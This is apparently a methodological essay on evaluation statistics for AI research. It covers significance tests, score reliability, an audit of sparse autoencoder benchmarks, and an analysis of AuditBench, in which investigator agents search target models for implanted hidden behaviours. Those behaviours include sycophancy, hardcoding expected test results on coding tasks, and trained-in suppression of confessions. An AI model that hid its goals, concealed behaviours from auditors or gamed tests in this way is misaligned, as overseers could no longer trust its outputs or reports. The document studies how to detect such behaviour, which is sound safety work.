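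Deutsch and colleagues recommend PERM-BOTH for its power and expect its conclusions to extend to new systems as well as new documents, but there is reason to doubt that they extend to new systems. The test swaps individual scores between the two metrics. In a table with many columns, this swaps about half of every row, so the shuffled metrics have nearly the same averages and nearly the same correlation with the criterion. Almost any observed difference is then large by comparison, even if it depends on two or three systems. With enough items, PERM-BOTH would give a significant result with just five tools. The simulation could not have revealed this problem because it measured the tests' power but not their false positive rate. For a claim about new tools, it is safer to swap whole tools or to bootstrap the difference by tool, although neither method will usually give a significant result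 in a small panel.

### Noisy scores and the value of more items

Noise in the scores also makes a good benchmark look worse than it is. If the errors in the benchmark and the criterion are independent, then on average

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(R₁R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores. With a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.9 × √0.56 = 0.67. The formula describes Pearson's correlation and is a good approximation for rank correlations.

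More items or repeated runs raise reliability. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, taking K times as many independent measurements changes a reliability of R to KR/(1 + (K − 1)R). Doubling the measurements on both sides would raise the reliabilities in this example to 0.89 and 0.82, and the expected correlation to 0.77.

A researcher might instead correct for the noise by dividing the observed correlation by √(R₁R₂). This is risky with few tools. An observed correlation of 0.8 and the same reliabilities would give 1.07, which is impossible. When Li and Ni applied the correction to two measures of how difficult training images are, the corrected correlation was beyond ±1 in 70 of 100 image classes, even though each class had about 500 images. They propose correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero. In their simulation with 20 units and reliabilities of 0.2, this rule ruled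 out correction 94% of the time, and the other usable corrections they report roughly doubled the mean squared error. With a small panel, it is better to report the uncorrected correlation alongside the two reliabilities.

The formula fails if the errors are not independent. When the benchmark and criterion scores come from the same training run, a lucky run may raise both and inflate the correlation. In a simulation by Li and Ni with two seeds, errors that correlated at 0.3 added 0.15 to the estimate. Scoring the benchmark on one run and the criterion on another avoids the problem.

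The benefit of adding test items depends on whether the tools are treated as a random sample. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) tested this on the datasets with 16 and 25 systems. People had judged 100 summaries from each system, and earlier studies had run the automatic metrics on only those 100. The paper instead ran the metrics on all 11,490 test documents, which reduced the variance of the metric scores by about 99%. With only documents resampled, the intervals for the correlations became 51% narrower on the first dataset and 16% narrower on the second. The reductions were 14% and 12% with both documents and systems resampled, and 1% and 6% with only systems resampled. Much of the remaining uncertainty came from having so few systems, and some came from the human scores, which still covered only 100 summaries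 per system.

More recent work on ranking language models has the same limitation. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that use one language model to judge the answers of others. It compared the resulting rankings of 18 models with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Most of the bootstrapped intervals narrowed as the number of prompts grew, but some stayed wide even with the full sets of 500 and 805 prompts. The narrower intervals came from methods that judged answers in pairs and then estimated each model's strength from its wins and losses.

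Gao and colleagues resampled prompts and comparisons but not the 18 models, so their intervals describe how well each method ranks those models. One of their best methods, which used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, had a ρ of 0.93. With 18 models, the Fisher interval for that value is 0.79 to 0.98, and adding prompts would barely narrow it.

### Very small panels and related tools

Resampling tools works badly when there are only a few. Five tools yield only 126 distinct resamples, ignoring order. In the invented table, where ρ is 0.9, the two rankings disagree only on the order of A and B. In 58% of bootstrap draws, A or B is missing, so ρ is exactly 1. The 95% interval over all possible draws is 0.11 to 1, which excludes zero even though the exact two-sided p-value for the same data is 0.083. If the two rankings had been identical, every usable resample would have given a correlation of 1,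 and the interval would have had zero width.

Bootstrap intervals are generally too narrow in small samples, and more bootstrap repetitions don't fix this. According to Hesterberg, a simple bootstrap interval for the average of five normally distributed observations misses the true value about 7.7% of the time on each side, so a nominal 95% interval contains it only about 85% of the time. With ten observations, it misses 4.8% of the time on each side. For five or six tools, a researcher should rely on the exact permutation test and describe any bootstrap interval as too narrow.

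A panel may also contain fewer independent tools than it appears to. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. Six were base models trained from scratch and the rest were fine-tuned from those six, so the 21 models form six families. Reward models often share base models in the same way. If a panel contains several tools from one developer or base model, the bootstrap should resample whole families.

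*Omni2Web* (2026), a benchmark for building websites, describes the procedure for test items. Its 918 tasks come from 129 web pages, and tasks from the same page share a layout and style. Each repetition draws 129 pages with replacement, and a page that is drawn twice contributes all its tasks twice. Every model is scored on the same draw, which keeps the comparisons paired. To resample tools, the researcher draws developers or base models instead of pages and includes all the tools that belong to each.

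Resampling whole clusters usually widens the intervals. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks language models by the research ideas they propose. Its intervals became 11% to 27% wider when it resampled 200 groups of six comparisons instead of 1,200 individual comparisons, but the most common ranking stayed the same. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), the intervals became about 1.5 times as wide in an analysis with only five distinct pairs of models.

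Results from so few clusters are unstable. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) sorted models into statistical tiers on a benchmark whose coding tasks come from 12 software repositories. The top tier had 13 models when the analysis treated tasks as independent, but 4 when it resampled by repository. The paper treats the second figure as a stress test because it could not establish that the method is accurate with 12 clusters. Resampling six families of tools would be even less reliable, since only 462 distinct resamples are possible. With so few families, a researcher can leave out one at a time and report every resulting correlation, as Wang and colleagues did with developers.

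## Checking a benchmark's own noise: sparse autoencoder scores

A researcher can measure some of a benchmark's noise directly by rerunning it on the same tool. In May 2026 Chanin did this for the scores that researchers use to rank sparse autoencoders. Chanin also checked whether each score can distinguish between similar autoencoders and whether it agrees with their true quality in an artificial case where that quality is known.

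A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts a model's internal activity at one point into a long list of numbers called latents, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero latent by its own direction and adds up the results to rebuild the original activity. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild that activity accurately from few nonzero latents. Researchers can use the latents to look for hidden behavior in a model, for example. But nobody has a list of the concepts that a real language model uses, so researchers can't check directly whether the latents match them. They rely instead on proxy scores, which measure things that a good autoencoder should do well.

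Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected eight such scores and applied them to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Chanin, who is also a co-author of SAEBench, audited six scores, one of which joined the suite later:

- Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to recognize a concept, such as French text, from only the k most relevant latents. It uses five datasets.
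- The sae-probes score is a later version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets and a more careful procedure for fitting the classifier.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier that has learned to rely on a misleading clue, such as gender when predicting profession. It switches off the N latents most associated with the clue and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns.
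- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the N latents that matter most for recognizing one class, such as one profession, and measures how much more this harms recognition of that class than of the others.
- Autointerp uses one language model to describe what a latent responds to, and another to predict from the description where the latent will be active.
- RAVEL edits latents to change one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in. It averages a "cause" score for changing that fact and an "isolation" score for leaving others alone, such as the language of Paris.

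### Rerunning the score on one autoencoder

Chanin computed each score five times on one public autoencoder, which has about 65,000 latents and takes its input from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. Each run used a new random seed and recomputed everything. The autoencoder stayed the same, so any spread in the results was noise from the evaluation.

The spread gives the smallest reliable difference, the gap between two autoencoders that chance would exceed only 5% of the time if they were equally good:

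1. Compute the standard deviation, s, of the five runs.
2. If a researcher scores two autoencoders once each, both scores contain noise, so the standard deviation of the gap is √2 times that of one score.
3. Because s is only an estimate from five runs, take the multiplier from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. It is 2.776, compared with 1.96 if the true standard deviation were known.
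4. The smallest reliable difference is 2.776 × √2 × s, or 3.93s.

| Score | Mean of five runs | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
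| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

On sae-probes, a gap of 0.01 between two autoencoders is reliable. On TPP with 50 latents, an autoencoder would have to score almost twice as high as the one tested here for a single run to show that it was better. On RAVEL, cause and isolation each vary by almost 0.02, but in opposite directions, so their average hardly moves. With only the cause score, a paper would need a gap almost twenty times as large as with the average.

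Some results based on SCR are too large for this noise to explain. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that some of their scores were noisy because they covered few concepts, but said that SCR showed clear differences, with advantages of 30% to 40% for the best designs. They emphasized N = 20, where Chanin's autoencoder had a mean of 0.263 and a standard deviation of 0.008. An advantage of 30% would be about 0.08, well above the smallest reliable difference of 0.03, so the case against SCR depends on the later checks.

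These thresholds do not necessarily apply to other autoencoders. Chanin repeated the exercise on three more, including one for a Llama model and one for GPT-2, and describes the standard deviations as varying by up to about a factor of two. The audit's full results show a wider range for some scores. For TPP with 50 latents, the standard deviation was 0.003 on the Llama autoencoder and 0.025 on one of the Gemma autoencoders. Researchers should therefore rerun the score on an autoencoder from their own study. The threshold also applies only to a single comparison chosen in advance. Among ten equally good autoencoders, an average of about two of the 45 possible pairs will differ by more than the threshold.

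Averaging several runs makes smaller gaps detectable. With S runs of each autoencoder, the threshold is t × s × √(2/S), where s is now the pooled spread of both sets of runs and t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. The threshold is 2.27s with three runs each and 1.46s with five. Chanin prints 1.6s and 1.0s, but these are lower than the audit's own formula gives, and using them would mean accepting too many chance differences as real.

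Reruns on a fixed autoencoder support claims about that autoencoder only. Most papers are meant to show that a design is better, and training the same design again produces a different autoencoder. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports scores over five training seeds. For one of its designs, the RAVEL average had a standard deviation of 0.009, nine times the figure from Chanin's reruns. For sae-probes with one latent, the standard deviation was 0.004, compared with 0.001 in the reruns. The comparison is rough because the autoencoders differ in other ways, but it suggests that evaluation noise can be a small part of the total variation in scores.

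### Splitting the variance between variants and training seeds

Chanin then trained four similar autoencoder variants to test whether the scores could distinguish them. All four were Matryoshka autoencoders, in which nested portions of the dictionary each learn to rebuild the activity on their own. They differed only in how many nested portions each training step used, from one to four. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds and scored nine saved copies, or snapshots, from the later part of each run, which gave 4 × 3 × 9 = 108 values of every score.

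The audit splits the variation in each score into three parts:

- between variants: the variance of the four variant averages
- between training seeds: the variance of the three run averages within a variant, averaged over the variants
- between snapshots: the variance within a single run, averaged over all twelve runs

Each part's share is that part divided by the sum of the parts. In a simulation of pure noise, the share between variants exceeded 0.20 in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials, so Chanin treated a share above 0.20 as a clear signal. Only 7 of 34 scores exceeded 0.20. Four of these are basic training statistics, such as how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the activity. Of the 28 scores meant to measure the quality of the latents, only three passed: sae-probes at k = 1, sae-probes at k = 5, and the RAVEL average. Many of those 28 are the same score at different settings.

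The simulation treated the nine snapshots of a run as independent, but they are copies of one autoencoder at different ages. This is the same error as counting five runs on one test item as five items. The independent units are the twelve training runs, and the published shares are enough to redo the test with those:

F = 3 × (share between variants) / (share between seeds).

The factor of 3 appears because each variant's average combines three runs. If the variants were equally good, F would usually be near 1. With four variants and twelve runs, F must exceed 4.07 to be significant at the 5% level. The fifth column of the table gives F, which is approximate because the shares are rounded.

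| Score | Share between variants | Share between seeds | Share between snapshots | F, with training runs as units | Different winners over three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | over 200 | 1 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 10 | 2 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 8 | 1 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 2.9 | 2 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.6 | 3 |
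| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 3 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 9 or more | 1 |

Both sae-probes scores still pass, but RAVEL does not. Its differences between variants are no larger than chance could plausibly produce with three training seeds per variant. TPP with 500 latents now passes easily, and the same variant scored highest with every seed. The share of its variation that lies between variants was low only because the score falls so much during training. Because of that decline, TPP with 500 latents may be a repeatable measure of something other than quality.

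On nine scores, including SCR at N = 10 and TPP at N = 10, each of the three seeds had a different winner. A researcher who trained each variant once would have named a different best variant with each seed. This illustrates the danger of relying on one seed well, but it is weak evidence about those nine scores. If a score were pure noise, three seeds would produce three different winners from four variants with probability (4 × 3 × 2)/4³, or 37.5%, so this would happen on about 13 of 34 such scores. Chanin makes the same point and does not treat the nine cases as separate evidence.

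A low share between variants could mean that the score is too noisy to detect a real difference, or that the variants represent concepts equally well, in which case no score should separate them. The four variants do differ in how well they rebuild the activity, and they ranked in the same order with every seed, but this doesn't show that their latents differ in quality. The experiment shows that these scores could not guide the choice between these four variants. To show that a score is insensitive, a researcher would need variants with a known difference in quality.

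Chanin also examined whether the scores agree with one another. The average rank correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44 on four very different autoencoders (two designs at two levels of sparsity) and 0.08 on the four similar variants. Agreement falls for the same reason that a benchmark's correlation with a criterion falls among tools of similar quality. The second comparison used 17 scores, and the average correlation among 17 unrelated rankings would usually be between about −0.10 and 0.10, so 0.08 is consistent with no agreement.

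The 0.44 is too high to be chance in that sense, but it probably overstates how consistently the scores rank the designs. Some of the 30 scores are versions of one another, and Chanin trained each of the four autoencoders only once, so the agreement may be specific to those training runs. Individual correlations mean very little with only four autoencoders. The audit highlights a ρ of −0.4 between sparse probing with one latent and with ten, but 18 of the 24 possible orderings give a correlation at least that far from zero.

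### Comparing the score with known features

A score can be repeatable and separate similar autoencoders but still measure the wrong thing. For the third step, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, which generates artificial activity from 16,384 known directions, and trained 35 autoencoders on it. These covered five designs at seven levels of sparsity, each with 4,096 latents. Because the directions are known, an autoencoder's true quality can be computed by matching every learned direction to a different known direction, as closely as possible overall, and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs. A perfect match gives an average of 1.

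Sparse probing with 16 latents correlated with true quality at 0.49 when the concept was a single known feature and at 0.87 when it was a combination of features. Sparse probing was less useful at the top of the range, because almost every autoencoder scored over 99% accuracy on single features while true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP with ten latents had a correlation of −0.03 with true quality.

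With ten latents, SCR's correlation with true quality was 0.65, higher than that of sparse probing on single features. A Fisher interval for 35 autoencoders runs from 0.37 to 0.82, although it should be wider because the 35 come from only five designs. But Chanin also built an oracle, an autoencoder with directions and activations copied exactly from the first 4,096 known features, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. SCR could therefore mislead a researcher choosing between two excellent autoencoders, even though it orders a mixed panel fairly well. The correlation also depends heavily on the number of latents. It was −0.15 with 100 latents and −0.64 with 500, where better autoencoders tended to score worse.

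Chanin's other evidence against SCR is weaker. On modified versions of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, which Chanin considers too wide a range to come from the random choice of tasks. But each correlation was computed from only five trained autoencoders, and a Fisher test of the difference between 0.90 and −0.10 gives a p-value of about 0.15. Sparse probing's correlation was exactly zero on one of the modified versions, which Chanin attributes to an unusual relation between sparsity and quality in that panel. A similar quirk of the panel could explain SCR's worst result.

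Real language models have no such answer key, but a score should at least rise as an autoencoder trains. With ten latents, SCR fell during training on two of the four very different autoencoders, by roughly 0.09 and 0.05. TPP rose on all four with ten latents but fell on all four with 50 or more.

This check assumes that longer training improves the latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on different amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). In one design, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Over the same range, SCR rose and fell irregularly and TPP barely changed. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that separating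 classes requires little data. The audit supports another explanation, that the latents improved without a matching rise in TPP.

The artificial activity in the third step is built as a sum of fixed directions, but a language model's activity may not have that structure. Autointerp and RAVEL need real text, so Chanin could not test them this way, and there is no comparable evidence that the RAVEL average tracks true quality. The comparisons between variants and over training used only one language model, Gemma-2-2b.

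### Scrambled and random autoencoders

A score is easier to interpret when the researcher knows what a useless tool would get. Chanin scored two damaged versions of a Gemma autoencoder. One kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder's directions, so that each latent was paired with the wrong direction. The other used random weights, adjusted so that the usual number of latents was active. The table gives averages over three runs of a shortened version of some of the tests.

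| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder had no effect on sae-probes, the most reliable score in the audit, because sae-probes uses only the encoder. A researcher who plans to edit a model's behavior with latents also needs a score that tests the decoder. Random weights reached 0.745 on sae-probes, so a paper that reported 0.75 without this comparison could make a worthless autoencoder look useful.

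At its usual setting, TPP could not reliably distinguish a trained autoencoder from a shuffled one, although Chanin counts it among the scores that detected both kinds of damage. The audit's standard deviations were 0.029 for the original version and 0.008 for the shuffled one. With three runs of each, the smallest reliable difference is 0.048, but the observed gap was 0.042.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger set of baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders in the normal way but restricted either the encoder or the decoder. The "frozen decoder" kept its random starting directions, and the "frozen encoder" kept its random starting weights. The "soft-frozen decoder" could adjust its directions as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. They argue that if a score measures learned concepts,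 normal autoencoders should clearly beat all three baselines.

The paper's headline result is that the baselines match normal autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing with RAVEL. The details support a weaker claim, because in the design behind those figures neither baseline matched the normal autoencoder on both probing and editing. The 0.69 on probing came from a frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing, and the 0.73 on editing came from a soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing.

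The samples are also too small to establish a match. The probing gap of 0.03 comes from three seeds per group, with standard deviations of 0.026 and 0.014, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.08. Across all designs and models, Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per score. Normal autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of the probing comparisons and 20 of the editing comparisons, and the rest were inconclusive.

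The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction can stay within the limit and still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in a space of this size (2,304 dimensions) typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The decoder therefore has a good deal of room to learn, although Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have almost no chance of coming close to an arbitrary concept. The fully frozen baselines are the cleaner test, and on editing in that layer they scored between 0.40 and 0.64, well below the normal 0.72.

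The criticism is more convincing for Llama-3-8B, another open model. A normal autoencoder scored 0.527 on editing, while a baseline whose training had failed scored 0.485. That baseline rebuilt none of the model's activity, and its probing accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. It probably scored this high because an edit that changes nothing also leaves every other fact intact, which earns a high isolation score. A RAVEL average near 0.5 can therefore mean that the autoencoder does nothing.

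Korznikov and colleagues also found a problem with the basic rebuilding scores, which gave the most stable rankings in Chanin's audit. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, one popular design reproduced 67% of the variance in the activity but recovered only three features. An autoencoder can therefore rank first consistently on such a score without having found more concepts than the others.

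### Simple methods as baselines

Random baselines show whether training an autoencoder achieved anything. A developer who wants to detect a concept or change a model's behavior also needs to know whether a simpler method would work better.

Chanin cites two studies from 2025 in which simpler methods outperformed sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues found that plain logistic regression on the model's activity did better than classifiers built on autoencoder latents when data were scarce, when labels were noisy and when the test data differed from the training data. On AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues for steering a model's output, autoencoders did worse than prompting and worse than a difference in means, which subtracts the model's average activity without a concept from its average activity with it.

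Karvonen and colleagues likewise acknowledge that baseline methods beat autoencoders on several SAEBench tasks. On RAVEL, a method trained directly on the facts to be edited scored 0.87, compared with about 0.70 for the autoencoder in Chanin's reruns. A 0.01 gain on that score may be statistically reliable and still leave most of the gap.

Board games allow both kinds of baseline in one experiment because the correct description of a position is known. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a test on a model trained on chess games. The best autoencoders scored 0.48 for matching their latents to facts about the board, compared with 0.11 for autoencoders trained on an untrained copy of the model and 0.98 for ordinary linear classifiers. The autoencoders had clearly learned something about chess, but the classifiers were much better at detecting facts chosen in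 advance.

### Use of the scores since the audit

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The evidence for dropping TPP is strong, because at its usual setting its scores are noisy and unrelated to true quality. The oracle's poor ranking and the reversal at large N are good reasons not to use SCR to choose between strong autoencoders.

Both scores are still in use. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (August 2026) reports them at seven values of N. Ghosh and colleagues (October) and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (November 2026) also include them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October) instead reports sae-probes and RAVEL with standard deviations over five training seeds, so readers can judge a gap between scores against the variation across seeds.

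Dropping SCR and TPP also weakens SAEBench's best-known finding. Karvonen and colleagues found the Matryoshka design best on five of eight scores at the usual levels of sparsity: SCR, TPP, RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption, which measures how often a specific latent fires in place of a general one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the design cut absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 in a test on the first letters of words. The same survey notes that board-game tests with known answers did not separate Matryoshka autoencoders from other designs.

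## Comparing tools across a small number of test settings

Precise scores in each setting aren't enough to choose a tool, because one tool can reliably beat another on one target model and reliably lose to it on the next. Statisticians call this reversal an interaction between tool and setting. In AuditBench, the investigator agent looked for hidden behaviours with and without transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program. When the behaviour was a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, the agent identified it in 41 of 64 investigations with the transcripts and 17 of 64 without them. When it was a tendency to withhold information from users who might harm animals, the agent identified it in 37 of 64 investigations with the transcripts and 60 of 64 without them.

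Both p-values are below 0.0001, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. Two researchers who each studied one of these behaviours would have reached confident but opposite conclusions about Petri. Running more investigations on the same behaviour would only have made each researcher more confident.

### Thirteen tool configurations on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each of their 14 behaviours by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of suppressing confessions. Half of the target models learned the behaviour from 40,000 fictional documents describing it, and the rest from 6,000 conversations, half of which were demonstrations. To suppress confessions, the researchers either fine-tuned a model on answers with the confessions edited out (supervised training) or used KTO, a method that also penalizes the original confessions. According to their March announcement,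 document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this training, and conversation-trained models on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

The default agent can only chat with the target. Each of the other 12 configurations adds one tool. The table gives the published success rates for the default and five of the tools, along with two columns calculated from them.

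| Tool added to the agent | Success over 56 models | Lead over default, in points | Spread across behaviours below which the lead is significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | +22.5 | 39 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% | +17.7 | 31 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | +16.1 | 28 |
| None (default) | 35.5% | – | – |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% | −4.6 | 8 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% | −13.2 | 23 |

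Text completion gives the target raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. User sampling makes the target write the user's message instead of its own, and prefilling supplies the first words of the target's answer. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent receives all the results. Scaffolding accounted for the improvement, since the plain versions of these tools scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than the default. Honesty steering adds a fixed pattern to the target's internal activity, which should make the target more honest.

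The overall averages combine very different results for different types of training. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of investigations of document-trained models with supervised training and 82.6% of those with KTO. Because the four groups are equal in size, its average on conversation-trained models must have been about 31%. The default agent scored about 34% on conversation-trained models in the paper's comparison, so nearly all of scaffolded text completion's 22.5-point overall lead comes from the document-trained half. Its overall average of 58.0% also depends on the proportion of document-trained models. If only a quarter of the models had been trained on documents, the same results would average about 45%.

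Nobody knows which type of training best resembles the way a hidden behaviour might arise in a future model, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many types. For someone choosing a tool, the rates by training type are more useful than the overall average.

The results of the five interpretability tools also depended on the type of training. These tools included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words). On document-trained models with supervised training, the five tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for the default. On conversation-trained models, the two rates were within one percentage point of each other.

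Readers disagreed about how far to generalize from this. In comments on the announcement by Sheshadri and colleagues, one reader called the result evidence against this kind of interpretability as a means of auditing, and was surprised that training against confessions had hurt these tools as much as the prompting tools. Another agreed but thought the result mostly counted against current methods, since the class is broad and much of it is unexplored. The second reading fits the design better, because a claim about interpretability tools in general would rest on a sample of only five. The comparison also mixes the type of tool with its scaffolding, since the three best prompting tools had a kind of scaffolding that none of the interpretability tools had.

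### Intervals clustered by behaviour

The 16 investigations of each target model show how a tool performs on that model. To generalize to new behaviours, a researcher should treat the 14 behaviours as the independent units, for the reasons given earlier for resampling whole clusters. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each behaviour, average the tool's success rate over all four versions, or 64 investigations, and subtract the default agent's rate.
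2. Compute the mean of the 14 differences and their standard deviation, s.
3. The 95% interval is the mean ± 2.160 × s/√14, where 2.160 is the multiplier from the t distribution with 13 degrees of freedom.

Sheshadri and colleagues plot the success rates for individual models and print counts for only a few behaviours, but for Petri those counts are enough to show that the interval around its average lead includes zero. Its lead was +37.5 points on agreeing with users and −35.9 points on animal welfare, and averaged −4.6 points over all 14 behaviours. The standard deviation is at least 14.6 points, the value it would have if the other 12 differences were all equal. The interval is therefore at least as wide as −13.0 to +3.8.

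The clustered interval does not support the conclusion that Petri's transcripts make the agent worse. A researcher who treated all 896 investigations with each tool as independent would reach that conclusion, because the interval would be −9.0 to −0.2 and the p-value 0.04. Petri's standard starting scenarios mostly give the target chances for sabotage, but few of the 14 behaviours involve sabotage, so another set of behaviours could easily have produced a positive average.

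The last column of the table applies the same formula in reverse to give the largest standard deviation across behaviours at which the lead would still be significant. For scaffolded text completion, that limit is 39 points. The standard deviation would be about that large if, for example, the tool led by 60 points on seven behaviours and trailed by 15 points on the other seven. Such a large variation seems unlikely, so the tool probably helps with behaviours taught in these four ways. The order of the three best tools is much less certain. Scaffolded text completion leads scaffolded user sampling by 4.8 points, which would be significant only if the standard deviation were below about 8 points, and the results for Petri show that differences between behaviours can be much larger.

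The effect of adding runs can be calculated too. Suppose that a tool's true lead varies across behaviours with a standard deviation of σ, and that each tool gets R investigations on each of K behaviours. If both succeed at a rate of about p, the standard error of the average lead is

√(σ²/K + 2p(1 − p)/(KR)).

With σ at 25 points, p at 0.5, 14 behaviours and 64 investigations of each, the standard error is 7.1 points. Running four times as many investigations per behaviour would reduce it to 6.8, and even an unlimited number would only reduce it to 6.7. Testing 28 behaviours with 32 investigations each would reduce it to 5.3 without adding investigations, although the researchers would have to train more models.

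### Target models used to develop the tools

Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 target models for tool development. These covered six behaviours, each taught in both ways and combined with supervised training against confession. The researchers used them to choose the steering strength and the filtering thresholds for the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens, which decodes a model's likely next words from an intermediate layer.

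These models appear to count towards the headline averages. The paper does not mention excluding them, and the March announcement describes the averages as covering all models. Animal welfare and agreeing with users are both development behaviours, and their totals of 64 investigations include all four versions.

The effect on the overall ranking is probably modest. If tuning gave a tool an extra 20 points on the 12 development models, its average over 56 models would be 4.3 points too high, which is less than the largest leads. The published parameter searches are for interpretability tools, so the bias may also favour those tools over the scaffolded ones that ranked highest.

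The bias could matter more within one type of training. Six of the 14 document-trained models with supervised training are development models, so the same 20 points on those six would raise the group's average by 8.6, more than the 6.7 points by which the interpretability tools beat the default there. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the conversation-trained models with supervised training also include six development models and showed no similar gain. But the paper's main example of success with interpretability tools is a development model, trained from documents to oppose AI regulation. On that model, activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 investigations, sparse autoencoders in 3 and the default agent in none.

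A stricter analysis would report the averages over the eight behaviours that were not used in development. Excluding only the 12 models would still leave the results with 12 others that have the same six behaviours.

### A tool's standalone score and its help to an agent

Full investigations are expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested most tools without an agent. They ran each tool on fixed inputs, gave the outputs to a language model in a single prompt, and asked it for ten guesses at the behaviour. In a separate test, a judge given the correct behaviour decided whether at least a tenth of the outputs were strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well on these tests did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

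The transcripts suggest three causes. Agents often used a tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat. Misleading output also distracted them, since models under honesty steering often reported faults they did not have. Finally, agents sometimes had the right evidence but drew no conclusion from it. In one case, the model being tested cheated on impossible coding tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed activity related to programming competitions, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

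Part of the gap may come from differences between the two tests. In the standalone test, the sparse autoencoder processed one question about the model's goal, whereas the agent received results from 50 prompts. Text completion always started from the word "Dear" in the standalone test, but the agent could choose its own text. To isolate the agent's contribution, a study would have to give the agent and the standalone judge the same tool outputs.

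A researcher could also test whether the standalone score predicts the agent's success. The standalone tests covered ten configurations, so a rank correlation would have to reach 0.65 to be significant. The result would apply only to the study's investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence.

### The sign test

Sheshadri and colleagues also count the behaviours on which a tool beat the default. Activation oracles beat it on 8 of 14 behaviours in the document-trained models with supervised training. The sign test gives the probability of a count at least this far from an even split if the tool and the default were equally likely to win on each behaviour. Of the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sequences of wins and losses, 6,476 (39.5%) contain at least eight wins, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.79. Eleven wins would give 0.057 and twelve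 would give 0.013, so a tool has to win on at least 12 of 14 behaviours to pass the 5% threshold.

This assumes that the other six behaviours were losses. The sign test leaves out ties, and ties are likely here because the default agent reliably finds several behaviours, such as flattery, without help. With eight wins, the p-value would be 0.04 if there were one loss and five ties, and 0.11 if there were two losses and four ties. A paper that counts wins should also report losses and ties.

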